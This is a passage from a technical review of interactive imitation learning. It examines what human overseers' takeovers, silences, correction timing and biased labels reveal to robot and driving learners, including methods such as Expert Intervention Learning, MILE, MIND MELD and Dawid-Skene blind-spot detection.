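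The measure itself also has problems. A small misstep should score only slightly above 1. If the arm is 50 steps from the goal, moving one step the wrong way and back adds two steps, which would give a score of 1.04. An average of 3.16 needs another explanation, such as actions with lasting consequences, states very close to the goal, or errors in the estimated values. The reference policy learned those values from experience, so they may be least reliable in the unusual states where people step in. Every task also had a fixed starting position and goal, which limited the situations the reference policy had to learn.

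A person may also be following a different plan that works just as well. In the same states, the estimated values were higher for the actions of the robot's final policy than for the human ones, even though both the person and the policy succeeded about 70–80% of the time. The researchers think the two had often found different solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or the right. The supervisor can't see the robot's whole plan and may interrupt a good approach from the right to start one from the left. The switch then counts as lost time in the score, and a robot that copies the correction may hesitate between the two approaches.

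### Stepping in when progress stalls

The people in this study tended to take over when the robot had made little recent progress, with the estimated value of its situation levelling off or falling. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good, relative to the best available, as at other times. Many simulated overseers instead intervene when the robot's latest action is bad enough.

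The researchers built a simple model from this. With V(s) as the estimated value of a state, the simulated person intervenes with one probability if

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ

and with another probability otherwise. The best fit to the human data looked back nine steps and set δ at −0.158. At that setting the model responds to a marked fall in value, which is a stronger condition than a mere pause.

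The table gives the model's results on data not used to fit it. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the model predicted.

| Model of when people intervene | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Quality of the latest action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

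Judging by the random model's score, people intervened at about 84 of every 1,000 steps. The progress model would predict about 51 of those interventions, and about 240 that never happened. It does better than the other models but leaves most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment unexplained. It did better at the less demanding task of comparing learning algorithms. When it replaced the human supervisor, six algorithms ranked in the same order by final success as they had in tests with four real people.

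The finding about stalled progress may be partly because participants were instructed to intervene when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. People given other instructions, such as to prevent damage, might intervene for other reasons.

### People who always steer too far or too late

Some errors in corrections are consistent enough to predict. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) studied this with a driving simulator. Participants watched a car drive towards a large orange ball and turned a steering wheel to indicate what the car should have done, but the wheel did not control the car. Some consistently turned too far and others not far enough. Some also responded late, while others anticipated the turn.

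To measure these habits, the researchers needed correct steering to compare against. A planning program found a path from each point to the ball, and a controller computed the steering to follow it. The researchers then aligned each person's steering with the correct steering in time. This separated errors of size from errors of timing, so a correct turn made half a second late was not counted as two wrong turns.

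These habits are a form of bias, so collecting more labels will not remove them, but a known bias can be undone. If someone always turns the wheel 30% too far, dividing each label by 1.3 would fix it. The personal model in *MIND MELD* learns similar but more flexible adjustments. It represents each person by a short list of numbers, then uses those numbers and the person's labels just before and after a given moment to predict how much to add to the label at that moment to correct it.

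The researchers trained the model on 76 people, who all labelled the same recorded drives, for which the correct labels were known. For each of 42 new people, they kept the model fixed and adjusted only the numbers representing that person, using labels for the same recordings. Repairing labels with the model improved them by 55% for the original group and 37.6% for the new one. On a new driving task, agents trained on repaired labels reached the ball 2.1 times as often as agents trained by ordinary DAgger, and 2.6 times as often as those trained by behaviour cloning. The repairs tended to help more for people who responded later (r = 0.36, p = 0.017).

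*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) describes an earlier pilot with 34 people, which found a 63% improvement on a recorded drive that the model had not seen. The paper states that the method assumes the task has one best solution. If a driver prefers the scenic route, the model will treat that preference as an error and move the label back towards the shortest path. The method also relies on people keeping the same habits across tasks, and on having some tasks with known answers. Both studies took place in a driving simulator, and the participants in the larger one were mostly students.

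*MIND MELD* also complicates the result from Laskey and colleagues. Even when the corrective labels were not repaired, agents trained on them stopped an average distance of 24.8 from the ball, compared with 28.2 for agents trained on demonstrations (p = 0.01). Labelling may have been easier because steering a car involves only one control, or because participants responded as the car moved instead of marking up a slowed-down video. Distance is a rough measure of driving, though, because a run also ended when the car hit an obstacle.

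### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

None of these studies compares the accuracy of demonstrations and live corrections by the same people in the same states. Researchers could do this in a simulator by saving a range of states from a robot's runs, including some where it is in trouble, and returning each participant to them several times. The participant would sometimes perform the task from the saved state, sometimes take over from a moving robot, and sometimes label a recording, in varying order. The controls and camera views would stay the same wherever the method allowed. The experiment should also vary how much warning people get, because someone who starts from a paused state has time to look around, while someone who takes over must react at once.

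Researchers could judge an action without relying on estimated values by having a competent controller finish the task many times from the resulting state. They would record how often it succeeded and how long it took, and accept any strategy that worked. They would need controllers that can continue more than one strategy, or the person's choice of plan would again look like a mistake.

Testing which method trains the better policy requires a separate experiment that gives each method equal human time. Kelly et al. and Mandlekar et al. matched the number of samples, which leaves out the time people spend watching a robot that needs no help. Both proposed experiments would also need many more participants. The 200,000 transitions in *Q-OIL* describe eight people in detail but provide little information about how much accuracy varies between people.

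## What can be learned from when an overseer steps in or stays silent?

At every step of a supervised run, the overseer either takes over or stays silent and lets the agent carry on. That choice is feedback, separate from any corrective action that follows, but HG-DAgger trains only on the corrective actions. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way may learn to get back to the middle of the road without learning to stay there. The overseer is also silent at most steps of a typical run, so interpreting silence would give the learner much more data.

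An overseer who stays silent may have judged the action acceptable, or at least not bad enough to be worth the effort of taking over. They may also have missed a problem, or noticed it and waited to see whether the agent would recover. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, observed the last two behaviors when people supervised a simulated car. Sometimes the expert did not react in time, and sometimes the expert watched a mistake develop slowly in case the car corrected it. The record is the same in all three cases: an action by the agent with no correction.

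### How much a takeover or a silence tells the learner

Suppose that 5% of an agent's actions are bad, and that the overseer stops 60% of the bad actions and 2% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 actions, 500 are bad, and the overseer stops 300 of those along with 190 good ones. About 61% of the stopped actions (300 of 490) are therefore bad, compared with about 2% of the actions the overseer allows (200 of 9,510).

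Without any feedback, the learner would estimate a 5% chance that an action is bad. A takeover raises that estimate twelvefold, to 60%, while silence cuts it by only a little more than half. The table shows how these estimates change when the overseer pays less attention.

| Overseer | Bad actions stopped | Good actions stopped | Interrupted action is bad | Uninterrupted action is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
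| Attentive | 60% | 2% | 61% | 2.1% |
| Looks away half the time | 30% | 1% | 61% | 3.6% |
| Watches, but sees half as many problems | 30% | 2% | 44% | 3.6% |
| Absent | 0% | 0% | – | 5% |

When an overseer sometimes looks away, their silence becomes less informative, but their takeovers stay as reliable as before because they happen only while the overseer is watching. An overseer who keeps watching but concentrates less may still take over needlessly, which makes takeovers less reliable too.

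The record alone does not show how attentive the overseer was. When the overseer in the example starts looking away half the time, takeovers fall from 4.9% of actions to about 2.5%. The same fall would occur with a fully attentive overseer if the agent improved until only 0.8% of its actions were bad.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured how often people miss a robot's failures. Sixty people each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm at any time. The researchers programmed the arm to fail 75% of the time for half the participants and 25% of the time for the rest. They falsely told all the participants that the robot was learning and that its successes would earn them extra pay.

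People missed 11.3% of the weak robot's failures but only 2.8% of the strong robot's. They needlessly corrected 2.0% of the weak robot's attempts that would have succeeded, and 9.8% of the strong robot's. The researchers had expected the reverse, since people might trust a strong robot too much. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness seems unlikely to explain the missed corrections, even though the weak robot needed 48 corrections per session and the strong one only 16, because participants missed more in the first half of the session than in the second.

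Combining these rates with the failure rates shows how much the meaning of silence can vary. Of the attempts that nobody corrected, about 26% failed with the weak robot and about 1% with the strong one. Of the attempts that somebody corrected, about 99% would have failed with the weak robot and about 77% with the strong one. The paper advises designers to be more wary of silence when the robot is highly competent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

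Participants also differed widely. The standard deviation for the rate of needless corrections of the strong robot was 17 percentage points, nearly twice the mean. Participants worked on a single task for about an hour and believed money was at stake, so people who supervise a mostly reliable agent all day may miss more.

### Expert Intervention Learning: silence as a limit on cost

Spencer and colleagues turn the overseer's timing into constraints on a cost function Q(s, a), which assigns a number to each action *a* in state *s*. The agent always chooses the action with the lowest cost. A fixed threshold B, set to zero in their experiments, separates acceptable actions from bad ones. The runs supply three kinds of constraint:

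- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions that the overseer left alone
- Q(s, a) > B for the agent's last few actions before a takeover
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every alternative a′, where *a* is the action that the overseer chose while in control

A broken constraint adds a penalty equal to the size of the violation. With B = 0, an uninterrupted action whose current cost is 0.3 adds a penalty of 0.3, while one whose cost is −2 adds nothing. An action whose cost is −0.4 just before a takeover adds 0.4. After each run, the learner adjusts Q to reduce the total penalty over all the data so far, and then the agent drives again.

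Under these rules, an uninterrupted action need not be better than the alternatives, so the agent can switch to another acceptable action later. An agent trained to copy its uninterrupted actions as if they were demonstrations would not have this flexibility.

The researchers tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. They counted the last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. The car planned 15 steps ahead, so it had usually been heading for trouble for that long, which was normally much longer than the person's reaction time.

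A human expert taught the real car to take a right-hand corner. HG-DAgger reached collision-free driving after 223 samples of the expert's control and Expert Intervention Learning after 311, while behaviour cloning still had not reached it after 1,680. But the car trained with HG-DAgger weaved from side to side. Its final jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human. On the real car, then, learning from the expert's silence, as Expert Intervention Learning does, led to smoother driving but did not prevent collisions any sooner. In simulation, where a program acted as overseer, Expert Intervention Learning needed the fewest samples of any method.

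The researchers had trained their human expert to step in at about the same level of danger every time. In simulations with other overseers, the agent did best after 200 steps of driving when the overseer was moderately strict. A very strict overseer had to do more of the driving and kept the agent out of varied situations it could have learned from, while a very lenient one gave it almost no feedback. In a racing game where the overseer was a program that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, both Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues expect that a novice overseer might have a similar effect.

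They also prove that the method can learn a near-optimal policy from the timing of takeovers alone, such as presses of an emergency stop button. The policy is near-optimal with respect to the labels that this timing produces, so it can satisfy the guarantee and still make a kind of mistake that the overseer regularly misses.

### MILE: silence as a result of what the overseer expects

A person supervising a moving robot usually has to decide whether to step in before seeing its next action. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) therefore models the decision as a comparison between what the person would do and what they expect the robot to do. In the paper's example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar on the edge of a worktop. People would probably step in because they expect the jar to break, and would be less likely to do so if it were plastic.

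In the model, Q(s, a) is the value of an action, so higher is now better. If a_h is the action the person would take, the probability of stepping in is

P(step in | s, a_h) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c),

where E[Q(s, a′)] is the average value of the actions the person expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The overall chance of a takeover in a state is the average of this probability over the actions the person might choose.

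Suppose the overseer's own action is worth 5 and the effort c is 1. If the overseer expects the robot's action to be worth 2, the chance of stepping in is Φ(2), or about 98%. The chance falls to 50% if they expect an action worth 4, and to about 16% if they expect one also worth 5. The formula does not include the robot's real action, so an overseer who expects an action worth 5 will stay silent 84% of the time, even if the robot is about to do something worth 2. In this model, silence is direct evidence of what the overseer expected, and it is evidence about the robot's action only if that expectation was right.

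The learner cannot observe Q, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people choose each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, which lets the formula be written using policies alone. The learner trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's new policy, which also stands in for what the person would do. The other represents what the person expects from the robot and is used only during training. Training adjusts both networks to predict at each step whether the person stepped in, and fits the policy to the person's corrective actions.

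In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat five other methods after training on a small number of runs, but the test favoured it because the simulated overseer used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in. On a real robot arm with a human overseer, MILE reached 80% success at fitting a block through a hole after four rounds of three runs each, while the other methods improved little.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked 10 people to supervise the arm, to test whether the formula describes real decisions. It predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network trained on data from earlier rounds, and better than always predicting silence, which would have been right about 60–70% of the time. All the participants had watched three of the robot's runs beforehand, so they had some idea of what to expect. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model assumes these expectations are accurate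 and leaves out people who wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before they step in.

### What the moment of takeover reveals

Two papers from 2026 look more closely at timing, but they use the same data, so they don't confirm each other independently. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising the shape-sorting arm. They credit the data to the 2025 study, which reports on only 60 people, so they have apparently added participants since. Wang and Fitzgerald used the 876 corrections from this dataset that began during the first 90% of the arm's planned movement.

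We can also infer from the numbers that about three-quarters of the corrections came in the last tenth of the movement. People may have been attentive and still corrected late, because in half of the programmed failures the arm was heading for a spot close to the right hole, which would be hard to recognise as a mistake until the end. Their standards also affected when they stepped in. When the arm took its normal, efficient path, participants in the 2025 study let the weak robot complete about 95% of its movement before correcting it, compared with 86% for the strong robot.

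*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* tests whether the time at which a person takes over can help a robot infer where they want it to go. The method uses Bayes' rule. If all goals are equally likely initially, the probability of a goal given the takeover time is proportional to the probability of a takeover at that time given the goal. Suppose a robot arm has been moving towards a red hole and the person grabs it just as it turns towards a blue one. A takeover at that moment is more likely if the person wants red, so red becomes the more probable goal.

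Adding timing to the position of the arm and the direction of the push helped the robot guess the goal from the first instant of a correction, as long as the correction came in the first 90% of the movement. When Wang and colleagues included later corrections, adding timing made the guess worse. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually let go very close to the goal.

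In the same paper, a model using seven features of the robot's motion predicted takeovers better than a model using one, which suggests that several aspects of the motion prompt people to step in. The seven-feature model processes the motion as a sequence, and the paper concludes from its good predictions that people respond to the robot's recent history as well as its current state. But the paper did not compare it with a model given only the current state. Wang and Fitzgerald tested this more directly. They trained models to estimate how good the robot's situation looked to the person at each moment, and then to forecast from these estimates the time remaining until the takeover. Shuffling the order of the estimates made the forecasts significantly worse for five of the six models.

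The most accurate forecasts of when a person would take over came from assuming that the person sees the robot's situation getting steadily worse until then. In one set of tests, these forecasts were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.11 seconds when the model assumed that the situation first improves and then deteriorates. A steady decline fits the finding in *Q-OIL* that people intervene when progress stalls. An adapted version of MILE also forecast less accurately, but Wang and Fitzgerald had changed it to learn values instead of policies, so this was not a test of the original. Because all the forecasts were for runs in which a takeover happened, they show that a model can estimate when a person will step in if it is given that they will. This is easier than telling whether a silent overseer approves or is not paying attention.

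### What delay does to the labels

If a car starts to drift out of its lane at step 100 and the driver takes over at step 140, just before it would hit a tree, HG-DAgger records only the driver's actions from step 140 on. The car learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment but gets no example of how to stop the drift.

A learner that treats every uninterrupted step as approved does worse, because it records all 40 steps of the drift as fine, including the last few before the takeover. If the learner instead counts the 15 steps before a takeover as bad, it penalizes steps 125 to 139, when the car may have been responding reasonably to an already bad situation. It still accepts the mistake at step 100 and the 24 steps after it. Widening the window to 40 steps would solve the problem in this case. But if the driver had taken over five steps after the mistake, the wider window would also penalize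 35 steps of good driving.

These errors are mostly bias. A person's delay varies between takeovers, but people take over only after seeing something to react to. Collecting more late takeovers would therefore keep shifting the blame in the same direction.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delayed intervention with a simulated humanoid robot. They gave HG-DAgger three datasets of equal size, in which a program acting as overseer intervened with low, average or high delay. The reward fell from 4,165 with low delay to 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. Runs also ended early about three times as often with high delay as with low delay.

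Zhu and colleagues used human overseers for three simulated driving tasks and asked them to become more tolerant as the car improved, so some takeovers were deliberately late. On a busy motorway, cars trained with Expert Intervention Learning crashed or left the road in every test run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger. Zhu and colleagues blame the assumption that uninterrupted driving is good, which led the learner to rate risky states too highly. They had tried to allow for late takeovers by counting driving as good only if it happened more than 30 steps before a takeover. On a roundabout, however, Expert Intervention Learning failed slightly less often than HG-DAgger (30% compared with 36%), so late takeovers don't always make silence a harmful training signal.

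In one method, the overseer rates each takeover afterwards on a four-point scale, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a takeover that came too late to prevent a crash. The rating indicates how much error had built up before the person acted. If a stretch of driving led to a takeover at level 3, it must have been worse than an uninterrupted stretch under an overseer who would have stepped in at level 3 or earlier. The method learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons, without deciding in advance which step caused a particular takeover.

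On the motorway, the method reduced the share of runs that ended early to 34%, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Part of the gain came from extra unsupervised runs, in which the method automatically gave crashes the top rating. Without those runs, the share was 50%. The overseers' own ratings also helped, since the share rose to 58% when the researchers replaced them with the level of tolerance they had asked for.

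A cruder remedy is to assume that every takeover is late and move it back in time. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) did this for a system that controls a car's speed. If a driver pressed a pedal between the 1,000-metre and 1,200-metre marks, the system extended the change in speed backwards by half its length, so that it began at 900 metres. The shift was limited to three seconds of driving. The system then averaged the driver's speed with its own, on the assumption that drivers also overreact.

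In a simulator study with 43 people, drivers intervened with a pedal for 22% of driving time with the standard system and 12% with the adaptive one. Everyone tried the standard system first, though, so practice may explain some of the drop. The researchers also didn't test a version that learned without stretching or averaging, so the study doesn't show whether either step helped. Treating takeovers as labels caused another problem, because the system also learned from pedal presses that drivers had not intended, and they found it difficult and irritating to undo what it had learned.

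### Novices step in sooner

Experience affects how long people wait before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. They could step in once per tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experts. Novices reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experts often gave the robot time to free itself.

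The researchers then continued each simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot covered. It explored more after help from experts and intermediates than from novices, whose help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Novices were still about as confident as experts, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, although only 19 people answered that question.

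Five experts are too few to show how experts in general behave, and the statistical tests treated 108 decisions by 27 people as independent. Allowing only one intervention per tunnel may also have encouraged people who understood the robot to save their intervention for later. If the pattern does hold more widely, an expert who stays silent for a few seconds after a robot gets stuck is often waiting to see what happens, so a learner that treated the silence as approval would be wrong more often with more skilled overseers.

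Asking the overseer directly can remove some of this ambiguity. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) describes a system that stops the robot when it predicts a failure and asks the person whether they agree. If the person says no, the robot continues and the system becomes less likely to predict failures. If the person has to stop the robot without being asked, the system becomes more likely to predict them. A "no" is a clearer sign of approval than silence because the person has been asked to look. The method only suits tasks in which the robot can safely stop halfway, and because the system asks only about the failures it predicts, the learner still has to interpret silence the rest of the time.

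## When does a different action mean a wrong action?

In a demonstration, the overseer's takeovers and silences aren't available as evidence, but the agent's actions can still be compared with the demonstrator's, and some mismatches point to mistakes. The number that do depends on how many actions are acceptable in each state and how strict the overseer is.

### Two views of the same road

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the states the overseer sees S_real and the agent's coarser states S_sim. An ambulance and a large white car are different states in S_real but the same state in S_sim.

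The agent arrives with a policy π_sim that it learned in the simulator. The overseer has a policy π_real, which gives the best action in each real state, and the acceptability function A(s, a), which equals 1 for unacceptable actions. An agent state s_sim is a blind spot, written B(s_sim) = 1, if

there is an s_real that looks like s_sim to the agent, with A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1.

The definition ignores frequency, so one ambulance among a thousand white cars is enough.

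The goal is to predict blind spots rather than retrain the policy, which could not treat the two vehicles differently even after retraining. The car can then ask a person for help in states it predicts are blind spots. It can predict blind spots in states that nobody has labelled only if they correlate with something the agent perceives, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, the simulated overseer accepted an action if its value was less than a cut-off δ below the best action's value. They set δ at a percentile of this shortfall, calculated over all the other actions in all states. At the 95th percentile, which they used for one of their two test games, the overseer objected only to about the worst 5% of possible mistakes. Their strict overseer accepted only the best action.

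### False alarms and missed failures

Harmless differences between the agent's action and the overseer's make safe states look like failures. Suppose the agent's action is a failure in 5% of states and differs harmlessly from the overseer's in 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 states, 50 are failures and 190 show a harmless difference, so only 50 of the 240 mismatches, or about 21%, are failures. An agent that treated every mismatch as a failure would ask for help in 24% of states, although it needs help in only 5%.

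State representation noise has the opposite effect and makes failures look safe. If one white vehicle in ten is an ambulance, the chance of having met no ambulance falls below 5% only after 29 encounters with white vehicles, and below 1% only after 44. Comparing an agent's actions with demonstrations is open to both errors, because a mismatch may be a harmless difference and a match may only show that the vehicle that time was an ordinary car.

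The name "action mismatch noise" is slightly misleading, because much of this error does not average out. An overseer who always overtakes slow lorries will disagree every time with an agent that always stays behind them. More drives by the same overseer repeat the false alarm, which makes it a bias. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) found an extreme case after cutting short the agent's training in the simulator. In many safe states, the agent always took a slightly worse action than the overseer. Those states never received an "acceptable" label, so no method of combining the labels could have identified them as safe.

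### The same mismatch under two standards

If a strict overseer gives the demonstrations in the example above, and each state has only one best action, then all 240 mismatches are failures by that overseer's standard. A lenient overseer might object to only 10 of them, so about 4% of the mismatches would be failures.

If both overseers take the best action when they drive, their demonstrations will be the same, so the learner cannot tell from demonstrations alone how seriously to take a mismatch. A strict standard makes mismatches more informative by counting more actions as failures. But staying behind the lorry then counts as an error even if overtaking is only slightly better, and the agent may ask for help with many things that hardly matter.

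### Five kinds of feedback

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five ways of collecting labels. The table lists the errors they attribute to each method and how its states are chosen.

| Feedback | What determines the states | State representation noise | Action mismatch noise | Coverage bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability labels on random states | Chance | Yes | No | No |
| Action mismatches on random states | Chance | Yes | Yes | No |
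| Demonstration, with the overseer reviewing mismatches | The overseer's policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Demonstration, with mismatches left unreviewed | The overseer's policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrections | The agent's policy, until the overseer redirects it | Yes | No | Yes |

The two random methods are baselines, since people do not normally give feedback on states drawn at random. In a reviewed demonstration, the overseer looks again at each mismatch and says whether the agent's action would have been acceptable. This removes the 190 false alarms in the example but requires the overseer to answer 240 questions.

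Corrections avoid action mismatch noise only if the learner interprets them narrowly, as a judgement on the action that the overseer interrupted. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses a broader interpretation, in which a simulated robot that is corrected treats every other action in that state as unacceptable. A robot that can move in four directions therefore marks three of them as bad, although the person objected to only one. The paper also tests demonstrations in which the robot labels every mismatch unacceptable. These demonstrations required less human guidance than corrections but were less effective at preventing side effects, such as broken vases.

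### Combining the labels

After many visits, each agent state has a list of labels that may contradict each other. A majority vote would give the state whichever label is more common. Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a 1979 method that estimates the true labels and the error rates together. It does this because calculating how often blind spots produce mismatches requires knowing which states are blind spots, and working out which states are probably blind spots requires knowing those rates. The algorithm uses expectation maximisation, which starts from a rough guess and alternates between the two calculations.

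Suppose demonstrations pass through each of four agent states 20 times. States A, B and C each produce 2 mismatches, and state D produces 8. Matches outnumber mismatches in every state, so all four count as safe under a majority vote.

1. It takes each state's share of mismatches as the initial probability that the state is a blind spot. This gives 10% for A, B and C and 40% for D.
2. It estimates the overall rates, counting each state partly as a blind spot and partly as safe. The four probabilities add up to 0.7, so the estimated share of blind spots is 0.7/4, or 17.5%. The estimated mismatch rate in blind spots is (3 × 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 8) / (0.7 × 20), or 27%. The same calculation for safe states gives 15%.
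3. It uses these rates to update the probability for each state. With *w* for the share of blind spots, *b* and *c* for the mismatch rates in blind spots and safe states, and *m* mismatches in *n* visits, the probability of a blind spot is

 w·bᵐ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵐ / [w·bᵐ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵐ + (1 − w)·cᵐ(1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵐ].

4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

| Estimate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
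|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blind spots | – | 17.5% | 22% | 25% |
| Mismatch rate in blind spots | – | 27% | 36% | 39% |
| Mismatch rate in safe states | – | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Probability that A, B or C is a blind spot | 10% | 4% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Probability that D is a blind spot | 40% | 76% | 97% | 99% |

The algorithm has no information about danger. It finds two groups of states with different mismatch rates and treats the states in the group with more mismatches as blind spots. This goes wrong if the safe states themselves fall into two groups. Suppose A and B never produce a mismatch, C is safe but produces 5 harmless ones, and D still produces 8. The estimated probability that C is a blind spot then rises from 25% to 28%, then to 83%, and finally to over 99%.

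Ramakrishnan and colleagues found this pattern in Catcher, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. Some fruit in the right half of the screen is harmful, but the agent cannot tell which. On the left, the agent and an optimal overseer always chose the same move. On the right, their moves sometimes differed even in safe states, and the algorithm separated the states without mismatches from all the others.

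The algorithm's accuracy rose from 48% to 93% when the overseer chose at random among the acceptable moves. Harmless mismatches then appeared in all the safe states, but at a clearly lower rate than mismatches in the blind spots. False alarms increased overall, but were easier to recognise because they were more evenly spread. This also shows that the overtaking driver is such a problem because the algorithm can allow for random variation more easily than for a fixed preference.

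### When one bad label is enough

With acceptability labels or corrections, a safe state should never receive an "unacceptable" label, because the agent's action is acceptable in every real situation that the state covers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues build this into the algorithm by fixing *c* at zero. A single "unacceptable" label then raises the probability that the state is a blind spot to 100%, however many "acceptable" labels it also has.

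The algorithm still has to judge states that have only "acceptable" labels. If 5% of states are blind spots and the dangerous variant appears in 10% of visits to each one, ten visits labeled "acceptable" lower the probability that a state is a blind spot from 5% to about 1.8%. The algorithm never declares the state certainly safe.

The constraint suits a simulated overseer that never objects without reason. But if an overseer needlessly objects to 2% of good actions, a safe state visited 50 times has a 64% chance of receiving at least one objection. The constrained algorithm would then permanently treat that state as a blind spot, and more visits could only increase the number of safe states it mislabels.

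### From labelled states to requests for help

The agent will also encounter states the overseer never labelled. To predict labels for them, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the features the agent can perceive. They weight each labelled state by the algorithm's confidence in its label.

Blind spots are usually rare, which makes training harder. If they make up 5% of states, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 95% of the time but never finds a blind spot. The researchers therefore oversample, repeating the blind-spot examples until both classes are the same size. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled states, including 50 blind spots. Setting aside 30% of the states for later leaves about 35 blind spots and 665 safe states, so the method uses each blind spot 19 times. The researchers choose the forest's settings by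 three-fold cross-validation, which tests on each third of the data after training on the other two. They keep the settings with the best F1 score, which penalises both missed blind spots and false alarms.

A classifier trained on this balanced data will overestimate how common blind spots are. The last step, calibration, corrects for this using the 300 states set aside earlier. It sets the threshold for asking for help so that the share of flagged states matches the share of blind spots that Dawid-Skene estimated, which here means flagging 15 of the 300. Calibration only sets how many states are flagged, so the classifier can still flag the wrong ones.

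An error in the estimated share of blind spots carries over into the threshold. If Dawid-Skene had put the share at 1%, the agent would have flagged only 3 of the 300 states and missed at least 12 of the 15 blind spots. The algorithm made a similar error with the overseer who chose at random among acceptable moves. It sorted the states better but underestimated the share, so the agent asked for help too rarely and earned less reward than after optimal demonstrations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues improved the result by using a third of the label budget for optimal demonstrations, from which they estimated the share, and the rest for varied ones.

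Dawid-Skene clearly beat majority voting when the overseer labelled random states. It did no better than majority voting on demonstrations from a lenient overseer, because there were too many harmless mismatches and the demonstrations passed through too few of the states that mattered.

### When no two actions are identical

The paddle in Catcher can move left, move right or stay still, so two actions either match or they don't. Two steering angles almost never match exactly, and the designer has to decide how large a difference counts. A common rule lets the learner act only if

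‖a_agent − a_expert‖² ≤ τ,

where the left side is the squared distance between the two actions and τ is a fixed threshold. If the actions differ by 0.2 in steering and 0.1 in throttle, the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.05.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) argues that no single threshold τ suits every state. A small steering difference is harmless on an open road but not beside a wall, so any fixed threshold is too strict in one place or too loose in the other. The paper adds a second condition based on the learner's uncertainty. In a pendulum-balancing task, it trained ten neural networks on the same data and let the learner act only if the networks' outputs were also close to each other. The paper reasons that experts tend to avoid danger, so states unfamiliar to the learner are more likely to be dangerous.

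This reasoning fails when the networks share a blind spot. If ten networks have all learned to drive past large white cars, they will agree on driving past the ambulance, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake. The expert's action would reveal it, but only while an expert is there to supply one.

The threshold can also change as feedback arrives. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, put an interval around the robot's intended action and adjust its width *q* whenever the expert provides an action:

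q_new = q + (γ/p)(err − α).

Here err is 1 if the expert's action falls outside the interval (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit), α is the share of misses the designer will tolerate, γ is a step size, and *p* is the probability of receiving feedback at that moment. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 degree and *p* = 0.5, each miss widens the interval by 1.8 degrees and each hit narrows it by 0.2. The width settles where about one expert action in ten falls outside. A wide interval prompts the robot to ask for help. When an expert who had taught a robot to wipe in a straight line switched to a zigzag, the robot asked more often and learned the new motion faster than with *EnsembleDAgger*. But the interval measures only how well the robot predicts the expert, so it would widen in the same way even if the straight line still cleaned the surface well.

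Zhu and colleagues model a more patient overseer, who steps in only when the accumulated error passes a tolerance threshold. Under that rule, a brief difference does not trigger a correction unless others follow it.

### Disagreement as a stand-in for a person

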